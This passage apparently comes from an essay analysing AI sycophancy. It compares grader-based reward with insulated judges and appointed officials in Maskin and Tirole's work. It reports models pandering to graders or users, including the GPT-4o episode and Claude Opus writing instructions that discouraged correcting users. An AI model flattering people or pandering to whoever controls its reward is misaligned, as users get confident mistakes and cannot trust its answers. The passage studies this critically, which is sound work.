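This arrangement has some of the advantages of a court. The principles stay the same whoever is asking, and they limit the discretion of a model that users cannot vote out. If the developer publishes them, outsiders can read and criticise them. The principles can also protect third parties such as the landlord.

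But a grader has to interpret the principles, and can read them as calling for sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that desirable qualities such as being useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw Claude Opus turn the goal of social harmony into instructions that discouraged correcting users. A principle such as "correct false claims politely" is harder to read this way than "be supportive".

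The grader can also share a misconception with users, like the mistaken checkers and raters in earlier sections. In that case, even complete insulation from users does not help, because the model panders to the grader. Users might see only a confident mistake.

When a model panders to a grader that ignores users' opinions, it has only one set of beliefs to satisfy, so it will make the same mistakes with everyone. This gives investigators more examples of each mistake to find than pandering to users would, but paired prompts that differ only in the user's opinion will not reveal them.

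On contested questions, the principles may also reflect the developer's opinions. A company that believes in strict copyright law could write principles that lead its model to present the arguments for strictness more favourably, and users' complaints would have no effect on the reward. This would be the trade-off Maskin and Tirole describe, in which shielding officials from the public's mistakes also shields those whose aims the public does not share.

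### What an insulated model follows

A model freed from approval follows the habits it acquired earlier in training, much as a judge freed from voters follows her own preferences. The comparison by Yang and colleagues showed that these earlier habits may already be very sycophantic.

Insulating a model from approval also doesn't give it a reason to investigate. Maskin and Tirole's judge looks for the right answer because she wants to leave a legacy. An AI agent that can search the internet will learn to look for evidence against the user's view only if its training rewards finding it. The developer therefore has to replace approval with a reward based on correct answers or written principles.

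Once he does so, the model is closer to a civil servant who ignores the voters but answers to a minister than to a judge with life tenure. Maskin and Tirole mention that most appointed officials are accountable to a supervisor in this way, but they leave such officials out of their analysis to avoid modeling what supervisors want and believe. Their comparison of judges and politicians therefore omits the arrangement that AI training most resembles.

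This reasoning can still be adapted to AI training. If a model ends up following whoever controls its reward, having a grader instead of users rate its answers improves them when the grader is right more often than the users. The grader probably is right more often about drug interactions or tax law, but probably not about a user's own symptoms or how her brother handled the last loan she gave him. A developer could therefore insulate the model from users' opinions about medicine while teaching it to believe what they report about their own lives.
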